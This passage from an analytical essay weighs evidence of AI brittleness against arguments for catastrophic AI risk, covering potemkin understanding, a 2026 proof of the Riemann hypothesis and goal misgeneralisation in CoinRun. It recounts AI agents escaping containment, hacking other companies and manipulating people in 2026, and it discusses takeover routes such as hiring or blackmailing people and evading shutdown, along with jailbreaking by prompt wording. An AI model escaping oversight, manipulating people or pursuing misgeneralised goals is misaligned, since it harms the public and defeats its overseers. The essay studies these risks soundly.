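A person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must understand the concept, because no human misunderstanding of it would produce the same answers. But a language model may misunderstand the concept in a way no person would. It could then answer every keystone question correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding. Exams designed for people are valid tests of language models only if the models misunderstand things in the same ways people do.

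"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" uses the ability to define a concept as its keystone, meaning the evidence that would normally show a person understands it. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to judge whether examples fitted the concept, write their own examples, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not follow it, and then correctly answered that its own words did not rhyme.

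After defining a concept correctly, models still failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. When judging examples, they gave the wrong answer about 28% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues report this rate as 55% because they doubled the error rate on this task so that pure guessing would score 100%. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, objects that the doubling inflates the numbers. This objection is fair for the judging task but doesn't affect the other two.

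A more serious problem is that Mancoridis and colleagues, unlike Jia and Liang, did not give people the same tasks. They answer the worry that the tasks were too hard with examples they think anyone who understood the concept would get right. But a student can recite the definition of iambic pentameter and be unable to write a line of it, so people may also show some gap between defining a concept and using it. Rhyme also depends on sound, which a model may be unable to get from tokens, just as it can't see the letters in "strawberry", though this could not explain the failures in game theory.

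Mancoridis and colleagues checked whether a correct definition is too easy a test by also requiring several correct judgements before they credited a model with the concept. The model then did only modestly better on further examples, so the gap between defining a concept and applying it does not come only from relying on a single question.

The researchers then tested whether the models contradicted themselves. They had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and asked it in a separate conversation whether the result fitted the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 30%. For o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason in steps before they answer, the figure was about 2%. But DeepSeek-R1 still failed 52% of the editing tasks, so a model that reasons in steps can apply a concept consistently but wrongly.

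For many of these models, then, defining a concept well did not reliably mean being able to use it. This weakens the argument that a system understands because it passes exams. But it doesn't show how much useful work a system with such gaps can do. The critics made forecasts about this that we can now check.

### What Chollet thought was out of reach

In the 2017 Keras Blog post, Chollet argued that nobody could train a deep learning model to read a new description of a software product and write the program, even with millions of descriptions paired with engineers' code as training data. He thought most programs cannot be expressed as a smooth transformation. He extended the claim to anything that requires reasoning, including long-term planning and the scientific method, and added that even learning to sort a list was tremendously difficult for a network.

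He was wrong about programming. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) compares models by the length of the software tasks they succeed at half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a person. That length was 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 16 hours, or 240 times as long, for Mythos, which Anthropic introduced in 2026.

Mathematics provides an even clearer case of reasoning. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that the proof consists of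 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that the proof is correct. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that a week earlier forecasters still expected a proof around 2035. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson joked about the same contrast in the title of his post, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, which uses a dismissive name for language models that dates from 2021.

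Chollet has a partial defence, because he was describing networks that map an input to an output in one go, whereas the models of 2026 write out intermediate steps, run programs and correct themselves when a program fails. But a deep network still writes the steps and the programs, so his claim that no amount of data would help was too strong. The Riemann result is a proof rather than an experiment, so it counts more against what he wrote about reasoning than against what he wrote about the scientific method.

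Chollet remained a critic of language models. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprinted an older remark in which he complained that OpenAI had set back progress towards general AI by five to ten years. He also designed ARC-AGI, a series of tests that measure how well a system copes with puzzles unlike any it has seen. This ability is close to the "extreme generalization" that he had said deep networks lack. The newest version puts a system into interactive environments without telling it the rules or the goal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it in September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On the previous version, the winning score in the annual competition rose from 24% to 91% within a year. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, credits the year's gains to symbolic reasoning and systems that adapt while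 they are being tested. If that is right, Chollet's forecast failed partly because engineers adopted methods like those he had recommended.

### How the critics read the proof

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing". He adds that Alpöge guided Claude for months and that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have found the proof alone. He argues that a system with general intelligence would not have needed a brilliant mathematician to guide it.

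Claude's need for guidance is a good reason to doubt that it could replace Alpöge, but a poor reason to doubt that it can reason, since a doctoral student who proves a theorem with an adviser's guidance has also reasoned. Marcus also objects that the result is 250,000 pages long and that mathematicians have not yet learned any general lessons from it. Romero explains that those pages were Alpöge's failed attempt at a readable version, and that the proof is the Lean code.

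The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede object on other grounds in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They hold that a proof must be intelligible and give people insight, and that the recent AI proofs do not meet this standard. On that definition, nobody has yet proved the Riemann hypothesis, although we now know that it is true. Their objection is about what readers gain from the proof, so it leaves open whether Claude understood the mathematics. The Lean check leaves this open too, because it shows that every step follows but not how Claude found the proof.

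The proof also doesn't refute Marcus's older claim that deep learning cannot become robust without explicit models of the world. It is evidence of Claude's ability, but not of its robustness, because nobody was trying to fool Claude while it worked.

### Why a chess exercise can be harder than a theorem

The checking may explain how an unreliable system can produce a proof of this length. Suppose a task has n steps and a model gets each one right with probability p. If it cannot recover from an error, it completes the task with probability pⁿ, which is about 37% for 1,000 steps at 99.9% reliability. Now suppose a checker catches every wrong step and the model may try each step twice. If its errors are independent, it fails both tries at a given step one time in a million, and it completes the task with probability 99.9%.

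The calculation depends on a checker that does not share the model's blind spots. Lean applies fixed logical rules, so it rejects a false step however plausible it looks to Claude. KataGo's search is a weaker safeguard because it relies on the same network that misjudges the ring. This may be why the adversary still won most games against a search of 10 million positions. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". By this reasoning, brittleness should hold systems back most where results are hard to test.

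Mineault and colleagues asked leading models of late 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, for a web application with three chess exercises, each of which the player can win in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of sound code, including a board with pieces the user could drag. But they often chose impossible positions, such as one in which it is White's turn although Black is already in check. The program had already loaded a chess library that could have detected this, but Claude did not use it. Mineault and colleagues argue that even a novice programmer would have checked that the exercises worked. They accept that newer models may handle this task but expect similar surprises elsewhere.

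They also looked for a more general sign of whether models recover from mistakes. If the risk of a fatal error is the same in every minute of work, the task length at which a worker succeeds 80% of the time is 0.32 times the length for 50% success. A lower ratio means the risk falls as the work goes on, as it would for someone who notices and corrects errors. The last column below applies each ratio to a worker who succeeds at one-hour tasks 80% of the time.

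| Worker | Ratio | Task length with 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Constant risk of error | 0.32 | 3 hours |
| Models from GPT-4 to Mythos | about 0.2 | 5 hours |
| People | 0.04 | 25 hours |

The ratio for models has hardly changed since GPT-4, while the tasks they can complete have become 240 times as long. Mineault and colleagues infer that engineers have made each step more reliable without making models much better at recovering from errors. The comparison with people is less certain, because a group that mixes experts with beginners would also show a falling risk of failure as the beginners drop out early, even if nobody corrected an error. Still, the figures suggest that models have so far become much more capable despite a persistent weakness.

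Uneven results like these also matter for the other forecast. In 2018, Mitchell was certain that predictions of imminent human-level AI would fail, including one by Shane Legg of DeepMind that machines would pass that level in the mid-2020s. In late 2026, AI is better than nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics but still makes mistakes that a novice would catch, so she was right under a demanding definition of "human-level". But she had also presented the lack of humanlike understanding as the barrier to further progress. Either AI systems have acquired some of that understanding since 2018, or they can progress much further without it than she expected.

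## The conflict between warnings of stupid AI and warnings of powerful AI

In 2018, Mitchell warned that misplaced trust was a greater danger than superintelligence. She quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who said that people worry about computers getting too smart and taking over, when in fact "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". Other researchers were warning of nearly the opposite, machines so good at reaching their goals that people could not stop them.

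In *VET*, Morris (2026) sorts claims about AI by valence, effectiveness and trajectory, which roughly mean whether AI is good, how well it works and where it is heading. Both warnings are that AI could do great harm, but they differ on how well it works and how far it will go.

### The two arguments in steps

The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the warning about powerful AI its best-known form in 2015, when he said that the real risk is competence rather than malice. By competence he meant effectiveness at reaching goals, which is not the linguists' contrast with performance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made the case at length in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Stuart Russell did so in *Human Compatible* (2019). In outline, it runs:

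1. People may build systems that far surpass them at nearly every kind of thinking, including science, strategy and social skill.
2. Such a system may have goals that differ from what people want.
3. A system that is much better than people at getting results would get its way even if they tried to stop it.
4. So building one could be a disaster, even if nobody intends any harm.

Russell imagines a superintelligent machine that is given the job of restoring carbon dioxide in the air to pre-industrial levels and decides to do it by reducing the human population to zero. Adversarial examples bear most directly on the third step, the competence premise, because a system that people can easily fool might fail to carry out its plan.

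The critics' argument can be set out in the same form:

1. Small or irrelevant changes make AI systems fail in ways that people do not.
2. They fail because they lack humanlike understanding.
3. General intelligence requires such understanding, so machines that surpass people at nearly everything are a long way off.
4. Meanwhile, people give today's systems important work without knowing when they will fail.
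5. So the danger to worry about is misplaced trust, and superintelligence can wait.

Someone who fears superintelligence can accept the first and fourth steps and the warning about trust. The conflict is over the claim that worrying about superintelligence can wait, which depends on the third step.

### Can great ability come without common sense?

Mitchell defended that step in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (Mitchell, 2019), a reply to Russell first printed in The New York Times. The machine in Russell's example can outwit all of humanity, yet it lacks the common sense to rule out killing everyone. Mitchell thinks this combination is probably impossible. She argues that reasoning in people is tightly connected with emotions, desires, a sense of self and social judgement. In her view, a generally intelligent machine would develop its goals along with such qualities by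 being embedded in human society, and its common sense and values would limit how it pursued those goals.

She also doubted that a machine could combine human flexibility with the speed and precision of a computer. Douglas Hofstadter had asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast, and answered "perhaps not". People cannot use their own neurons to add up a grocery bill, and a thinking program might have no better access to the circuits it runs on. Language models partly support this. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by a roundabout method, although its chips perform billions of exact additions every second. But a model can write a short program to do the sum, so its lack of access to its own circuits does little to limit it.

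Mitchell conceded that she could not prove her main claim, and the critics' own evidence counts against it. Cases like the panda and KataGo's ring matter to them because they show systems with one ability but not another that accompanies it in people. If the systems built so far can have skill without common sense, it is risky to assume that a more powerful one will have both. Mitchell can reply that she was writing about general intelligence and that these systems are narrow or uneven. But an uneven system might still do enormous harm without ever being generally intelligent in her sense.

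She also conflates knowing what people want with wanting it. Russell's machine could carry on even if it predicted that people would object. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, a 2017 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superhuman AI, illustrates this with an agent that rates every plan by how many paperclips it would produce. The agent could follow every step of an eloquent argument for writing poetry instead and still build the paperclip factory. Common sense would restrain a machine only if its goals gave it a reason to act on what it knew.

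### Dates and probabilities

In 2019 Mitchell expected general AI to take "many decades, if not centuries". In *The Problem*, a more recent introduction from MIRI, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write that they would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares, MIRI's president, has not paid into his retirement savings for a decade, and that in October 2026 he thought it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left.

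By June 2026 Mitchell was more cautious about forecasting. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, she doubts that anyone has become much better at predicting the future of AI, and recalls some failed predictions. Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would do any human work within twenty years. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would surpass them within five years, but ten years later hospitals are short of radiologists. All her examples were too optimistic about AI. Chollet's forecast about programming and her own expectation that progress would stall at the barrier of meaning underestimated AI, or at least look much weaker after the events of 2026.

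The dispute over when superintelligence might arrive resolves less of the conflict than both sides sometimes suggest. Bostrom and Russell argued that even a small chance of superintelligence in the foreseeable future justifies preparing now. In a 2017 essay, MIRI likewise denied that work on the problem depends on superintelligence being close. If Mitchell's estimate had been right, the danger would still have been real, though less urgent.

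Estimates of the danger vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 10% to 20% from Hinton. LeCun calls every figure a wild guess and considers the danger "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The figures are hard to compare because some people mean human extinction and others mean the collapse of civilization or a loss of control. None comes from a method anyone could check, so they are better evidence of people's worry than of the actual risk.

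### Does a catastrophe require understanding?

Whether the two warnings conflict depends on what "understanding" means. Suppose the person in Searle's Chinese Room followed written instructions for a cyberattack. The attack would do the same damage whether or not that person understood the instructions. So a machine with no body and no inner experience could still be dangerous, even if Bishop's argument and Chollet's appeal to the body are right about understanding.

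The behavioural and causal senses of understanding are more relevant. To outmanoeuvre people who resist it, a system would have to predict the effects of untried actions and keep performing well as circumstances changed. Brittleness is evidence of weakness at both, so critics can reasonably use it to lower their estimate of what an AI could do by itself.

In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (March 2023), Marcus described a danger that requires neither sense of understanding. He distinguished between the danger of superintelligent machines beyond our control and that of "Mediocre AI", which is unreliable but widely deployed and connected to the world. He thought the second was the immediate problem, because the decisive factor is often power rather than intelligence, and power often amounts to access. For example, a fool with nuclear launch codes could destroy the world. Marcus noted that the company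 Adept.AI had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any software, and worried that criminals and terrorists would use such models for fraud, propaganda or worse.

Access also matters to the competence premise. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who struggles all day to fetch water, with Bob, an average American of this century who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from knowledge accumulated by millions of people and a society that lets him use it. Grace infers that cleverness alone would not make an AI powerful. An AI could learn most of what people know by reading, and Grace guesses that it would be better at this than we are, but its power would still depend on the rights, money and positions that people allowed it. People might refuse to grant these because they cannot predict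 how such a system will behave, and an employer who can get the job done with people and simpler tools has a reason to do so.

Grace's reassurance relies on people withholding access from systems they have no good reason to trust. Mitchell and Domingos warn that people give such systems access anyway. If they are right, their warning explains how a capable system with the wrong goals would get the access that makes it dangerous, and the risk argument needs that explanation. This is one reason not to treat the warnings about stupid AI and powerful AI as rivals.

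### Could people fool a hostile AI?

Brittleness has also inspired jokes about how easily people would defeat rebellious robots. At Davos in 2018, Justine Cassell of Carnegie Mellon University advised anyone afraid of an android revolution to "just stand in a puddle", where the robot would electrocute itself (Fortune, 2018). She added that anyone without a puddle could stand still for 40 minutes until the robot's battery ran out. Scientific American's *System Crashes Will Forestall the Robot Apocalypse* recommends going into a room and closing the door. In *How to Survive a Robot Uprising*, the roboticist Daniel Wilson gives humorous instructions for fooling a robot's recognition of faces and walks, which would be an adversarial attack.

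Adam Elkus makes a serious case for a related idea in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023). He borrows the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's idea of friction, meaning everything that goes wrong when a plan is carried out. Vladimir Putin planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine almost alone, and depended on informants and officials who told him what he wanted to hear. A scheming AI would also depend on people, and people cheat machines. Uber and Lyft drivers, for example, have colluded to trick the companies' software into raising prices. Elkus complains that in stories of AI takeover, human greed and folly only ever help the machine. He grants that this does not decisively refute the stories.

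MIRI's essay answers several versions of this objection from a talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski. One was that Stephen Hawking, for all his intelligence, could not have forced a cat into a carrier. MIRI replies that an AI with an internet connection could hire someone to do it, and that people are easier than cats to persuade, pay or blackmail through text alone. Such an AI would not need to get past closed doors or puddles itself. Cegłowski also noted that emus outmanoeuvred the Australian army in the 1930s. MIRI answers that repeated encounters favour the more adaptive side, as when people who had fought rats with clubs and cats later turned to traps, poison and birth control.

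Rats, however, have never been able to study humans in a laboratory. KataGo's attackers could study their opponent this way. They had a fixed copy to practise against, they could play as many games as they liked, and the copy did not learn between attempts. A company that had trained a dangerous model would have the first two advantages before releasing it, and could also use the model's gradients. People trying to fool an AI already operating outside their control might have none of the three, and they could not rely on a weakness they had found in an earlier model.

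Even if an AI usually fails, how much this protects people depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose each attempt at something catastrophic succeeds with probability s, and each failure leads people to notice and shut the system down for good with probability d. If the system can otherwise keep trying, its chance of eventually succeeding is

s / (s + d(1 − s)).

A brittle system that succeeds in only 2% of its attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts if people never respond to its failures. If each failure has a 5% chance of causing a permanent shutdown, the system's chance of ever succeeding is about 29%, and if each has a 25% chance, it is about 8%. The success and shutdown rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the system does not improve, but it shows that brittleness protects people mainly by giving them warning. The protection disappears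 if they do not notice the failures or do not act on them.

The events of 2026 are a partial test. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recount that AI agents broke loose within OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet. In July they began hacking other companies, while agents in a similar incident at Anthropic manipulated people. OpenAI first described its incident publicly at the end of July, and in August it emerged that things had been much worse than OpenAI had implied. These agents came from the same period as models that set impossible chess exercises, so any brittleness they had did not keep them contained. But they did not cause a catastrophe, and people eventually found out. The incidents support the view that a brittle system can do serious harm, but they don't show whether it could defeat a determined human response.

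### Can warnings of powerful AI ignore brittleness?

Go is poor evidence for a reply that someone who fears superintelligence might make, that all such weaknesses will vanish as machines improve. Bensinger and colleagues use the game to argue that nothing stops AI at the human level. Within a year, programs went from never winning a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. This is good evidence of how quickly ability can grow, but about five years later an amateur with a learned trick beat an even stronger program.

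In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, but they also write that today's systems have a kind of shallowness. *The Shallowness of Current AIs*, on the book's website, gives the Go program KataGo as one example. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck in loops while playing a simple Pokémon game, and other models had trouble reading analogue clocks that most nine- and ten-year-olds can read. Models also gave the trick answer to a well-known riddle about a doctor after someone had reworded it to remove the trick. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude only that nobody knows how long the shallowness will last.

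The weakness has so far lasted through large gains in ability. Mitchell's 2026 essay describes tests by researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant remarks to simple arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The answer is 190 whatever their size. Every model the researchers tested in 2025 did substantially worse when such remarks were added. The sentence about Jeff Dean had misled reading programs in a similar way eight years earlier. Mitchell also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in late 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

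In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between how well it does on tasks whose results are easy to check and on open-ended tasks. They had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This fits the earlier contrast between the proof that Lean could check and the chess exercises that nobody had checked. It is also relevant to the fear that AI will rapidly improve itself, since research is partly open-ended. Kapoor and colleagues still take that possibility seriously and plan to repeat the tests with better models.

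All this evidence is about brittleness in general. Particular failures often disappear within a year or two, and critics then find others. A risk advocate can fairly say that a weakness that keeps changing is little use as a defence. But risk advocates have two good reasons to study brittleness.

The risk argument has to establish that a hostile system would succeed, and brittleness affects whether it would. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists this among the questions the book does not settle, along with how hard it is to give AI the right goals and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. A system that fails at a critical moment might reveal its intentions while people can still respond. If brittleness lasts until machines are very powerful, the period of visible and survivable failures could be longer than Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

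Brittleness can also make a powerful system more dangerous. Mitchell notes that people can still use carefully worded prompts to get models to reveal information they were extensively trained to withhold. An attacker gains little by tricking a weak model this way, but could gain a great deal from a model that can break into protected computers. This harm requires both a model that can do what the attacker wants and a safeguard that fails, so anyone who considers only capability or only brittleness will miss it.

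### People who hold both worries

Marcus and Hinton disagree about nearly everything to do with deep learning. In *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*, Marcus wrote in 2023 that Hinton thinks neural networks understand the world and that he himself thinks they do not. Yet he agreed with every worry Hinton expressed on leaving Google that spring: floods of false text and pictures, misuse by bad actors, and machines that learn unexpected behaviour from their data. The third worry could apply equally to a network that classifies pandas as gibbons.

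Hinton's estimates of the risk from AI have varied. He has given a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, said in April 2024 that the existential risk was more than 50%, and more recently gave the 10% to 20% that Axios reports. In 2020 he said that image networks use very different information from people, but he still became one of the most prominent people to warn about the AI systems that followed.

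Marcus added a concern about powerful AI without giving up his old one. In March 2023 he wrote that his beliefs had not changed and that language models were an "off-ramp" on the road to general intelligence. But he also agreed with Hinton that catastrophe was "not inconceivable", and that month he signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. He did not sign the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that business leaders and researchers published two months later, as CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reports. According to the Taipei Times (2023), he told an interviewer that he was "not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now", because the scenarios were not concrete enough. He was more worried about poor control over the systems people were already building. His response to Yudkowsky and Soares two years later, *If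 Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, begins "Don't panic. Don't dismiss."

Others have worked on both concerns. Sutskever co-wrote the 2013 paper that introduced adversarial examples for deep networks, and he now runs Safe Superintelligence. Russell answered sceptics in the 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, and in 2022 he co-wrote the first paper on attacking KataGo.

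| Person | View of the networks | View of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | They understand, but image networks use different information from people | 10% to 20% |
| Sutskever | They learn about the world, but generalise much worse than people | Signed the extinction statement |
| Bengio | In 2019, they could not tell which features matter | Signed the extinction statement |
| Marcus | They do not understand | Serious, though in 2023 he was not very concerned about extinction |
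| LeCun | Training on language alone will never approximate human intelligence | Less likely than nuclear holocaust |
| Mitchell | They lack humanlike understanding | In 2019, fears of superintelligence belonged to science fiction |

Marcus and LeCun both doubt that language models lead to general intelligence, but they disagree about how much danger AI poses. Bengio agreed with much of the critics' assessment of networks' limits and still signed the statement. People who think networks understand little can therefore hold almost any view of the risk. These three disagree mainly about whether someone will overcome the limits soon, and how much damage a system could do before then.

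### Unfamiliar situations and public policy

Both warnings concern systems that people test in one set of conditions and then rely on in another. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. Russell's climate machine is an imaginary case of the same kind, since its designers would learn what it does with unlimited power only after giving it that power. A hospital can replace a bad tool once doctors notice the missed cases, but people who warn of powerful AI fear a first failure that leaves nobody able to correct it.

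This shared concern has produced some agreement about policy. In November 2025, writers who expected superintelligence within a few years and defenders of the "normal technology" view jointly published *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025). They accepted that AI systems could still fail at routine tasks in 2029, even if their economic effect by then matched the internet's. They also agreed that nobody has solved how to align AI with human aims, and that AI should not control critical systems on its own. Someone can support that last rule because AI is too unreliable or because it might become too powerful.

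The larger disagreement is over whether to stop the most advanced systems from being built. MIRI wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative, but argue in their November 2026 essay that people and organisations change slowly, which limits how fast AI can affect the world. Even if AI greatly speeds up drug discovery, for example, a new drug still needs years of clinical trials. They regard alignment as one defence among many and want more work on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

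Their argument about delays is stronger for beneficial uses than for harmful ones. A company needs approval to sell a drug, but someone planning to release a poison would not seek approval. An attacker still has to obtain materials and avoid detection, and resilience is meant to add further obstacles. But resilience helps only against harms a society can recover from, and they and MIRI disagree about whether AI could cause a worse one.

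Mitchell suggests that the policies people favor depend partly on their metaphor for AI. Those who see it as a tool will want to regulate its uses, as with medical devices and cars. Those who see it as an agent that might go "rogue" will want stricter measures, such as limits on the computing power used for training. She is right that the metaphor influences people, but the two kinds of rule are compatible. A hospital can require evidence that a model works on its own patients, and a government can separately require the model's developer to show that it stays contained during training. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, shares the fear of rapid self-improvement. Rules about how hospitals use AI would not reduce that danger, and limits on training would not have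 found the missed cases of sepsis.

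## Adversarial examples as evidence that a capable system may pursue the wrong goal

Brittleness counts against the competence premise, but safety researchers have used adversarial examples to support another premise of the same argument, that a system may have goals people did not intend. They accept the critics' point that a network can score highly without learning the concept its designers had in mind, and they apply it to concepts that describe goals. While a classifier with the wrong concept of a panda mislabels some photographs, a capable agent with the wrong concept of a reliable power grid might skilfully pursue something nobody wants.

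### From pictures to goals

Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues linked adversarial examples to the risk of a system pursuing the wrong goal in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Much of their paper concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and training strengthens whatever earns a high numerical reward. They pointed out that a reward for anything sophisticated has to refer to abstract concepts. Designers may need neural networks to recognise those concepts, and adversarial examples can fool neural networks. A 2017 post by Goodfellow and others at OpenAI presented adversarial examples as a concrete safety problem that researchers could start on at once, since even simple systems were already behaving in ways their designers had not intended.

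Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed in 2018 about whether better training would solve the problem. Zack Davis quotes their exchange in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. Yudkowsky expected ordinary training to leave "weird squiggles" in what a network learned. These are special inputs that look typical to the network but break the intended labelling. He doubted that anyone would have a competitive system without them by the time people tried to build general AI, though he would have recommended giving Goodfellow $1 billion if Goodfellow could use it productively. Christiano replied that classifying every perturbed image correctly probably takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them. With enough of both, he thought, adversarial training would probably work.

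Later results favour Christiano in principle, because Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that adversarial training could make networks about as robust to adversarial examples as people are. The results favour Yudkowsky in practice, because this would take an impractical amount of computation.

Gleave, who had helped to attack KataGo, argued in a 2023 essay that safety plans should assume such weaknesses will persist. Many of these plans train one model on the judgements of another, which rewards the first model for finding the second one's weak points. Davis similarly argues that a function used to rate an AI system's possible actions may be right about nearly all ordinary actions and still be unsafe to guide an enormous search through unusual ones.

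An experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, which Davis describes, shows that a network can score nearly perfectly and still make such errors. They trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, in a high-dimensional space. After training on a million points, it made no mistakes on 10 million new ones. Yet the network had learned an ellipsoid as its boundary, and along most of its axes the ellipsoid lay inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one. The network therefore misclassified some points on the spheres, although random testing almost never found them.

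Davis was still cautiously hopeful. Gaziv and colleagues had found that attacks on adversarially trained networks also change what people see, which suggests that better training can bring a network's boundaries closer to ours. One reader replied in the comments that adversarial training only treats symptoms. It requires engineers to specify which changes an attacker may make and to know the right answer for each altered input. With photographs, they can assume that a panda with slightly different pixels is still a panda. No such rule exists for the plans a powerful optimiser might find, and having people judge each plan would be slow, even if the plans could not fool them.

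Another reader doubted that a robust boundary exists for many categories, such as profitable business plans, because a tiny change to a plan can transform the outcome. The reply was that a boundary can be complicated and still learnable. The labeling problem is more serious because it remains even if a suitable boundary exists.

### The coin at the end of the level

A system can acquire the wrong goal without any attacker or wide search. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for collecting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In the test, the team placed it in a random spot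 that the agent could reach.

The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation because the agent's abilities carried over to the new levels but its goal did not. In a rerun described in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. An agent can run into coins by accident, and the trained agent did not seek the coin out. It kept moving right after passing it.

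To find out what the agent was pursuing, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end permeable. An agent whose goal was the wall should have stopped there. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. A second network, used in training to estimate future reward, gave its highest estimates near the wall, whether or not a coin was visible. Two parts of the same system had therefore learned different proxies for the coin.

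The team found similar results in three other games.

| Game | What earns the reward | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Collecting the coin | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the end |
| Maze with cheese | Reaching the cheese | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with a line | Reaching a yellow line | One yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Usually went to the gem (89%) |
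| Keys and chests | Opening chests, which uses up keys | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

In the maze with a line, training did not determine whether colour or shape mattered, so the agent's choice was wrong only relative to what the designers intended.

Langosco and colleagues compare these failures with adversarial examples. When a classifier mislabels a picture, it is hard to say whether it has failed at its task or succeeded at a slightly different one. If Ilyas and colleagues are right about non-robust features, some fooled networks have succeeded at a different task. The distinction is clearer in a game, where an agent's skill in moving around is separate from its choice of where to go.

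The team also gave a formal definition. Let τ be the path an agent takes in the test. Let p_agt(τ) be the probability of that path for something that pursues a reward, averaged over many possible rewards, and p_dev(τ) its average probability for policies that pursue nothing. An agent's goal has misgeneralised if it earns little reward and, on average,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

In a small grid world, the probability that a path came from a goal-directed agent was 0.9999 when the path led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, and 0.07 when the agent got stuck. This calculation becomes impractical in large environments. On this definition, a goal is only a pattern in behaviour, so "move right" can count as a goal even if some would call it a habit. That is enough for the safety argument, because a system's effects depend on what it does.

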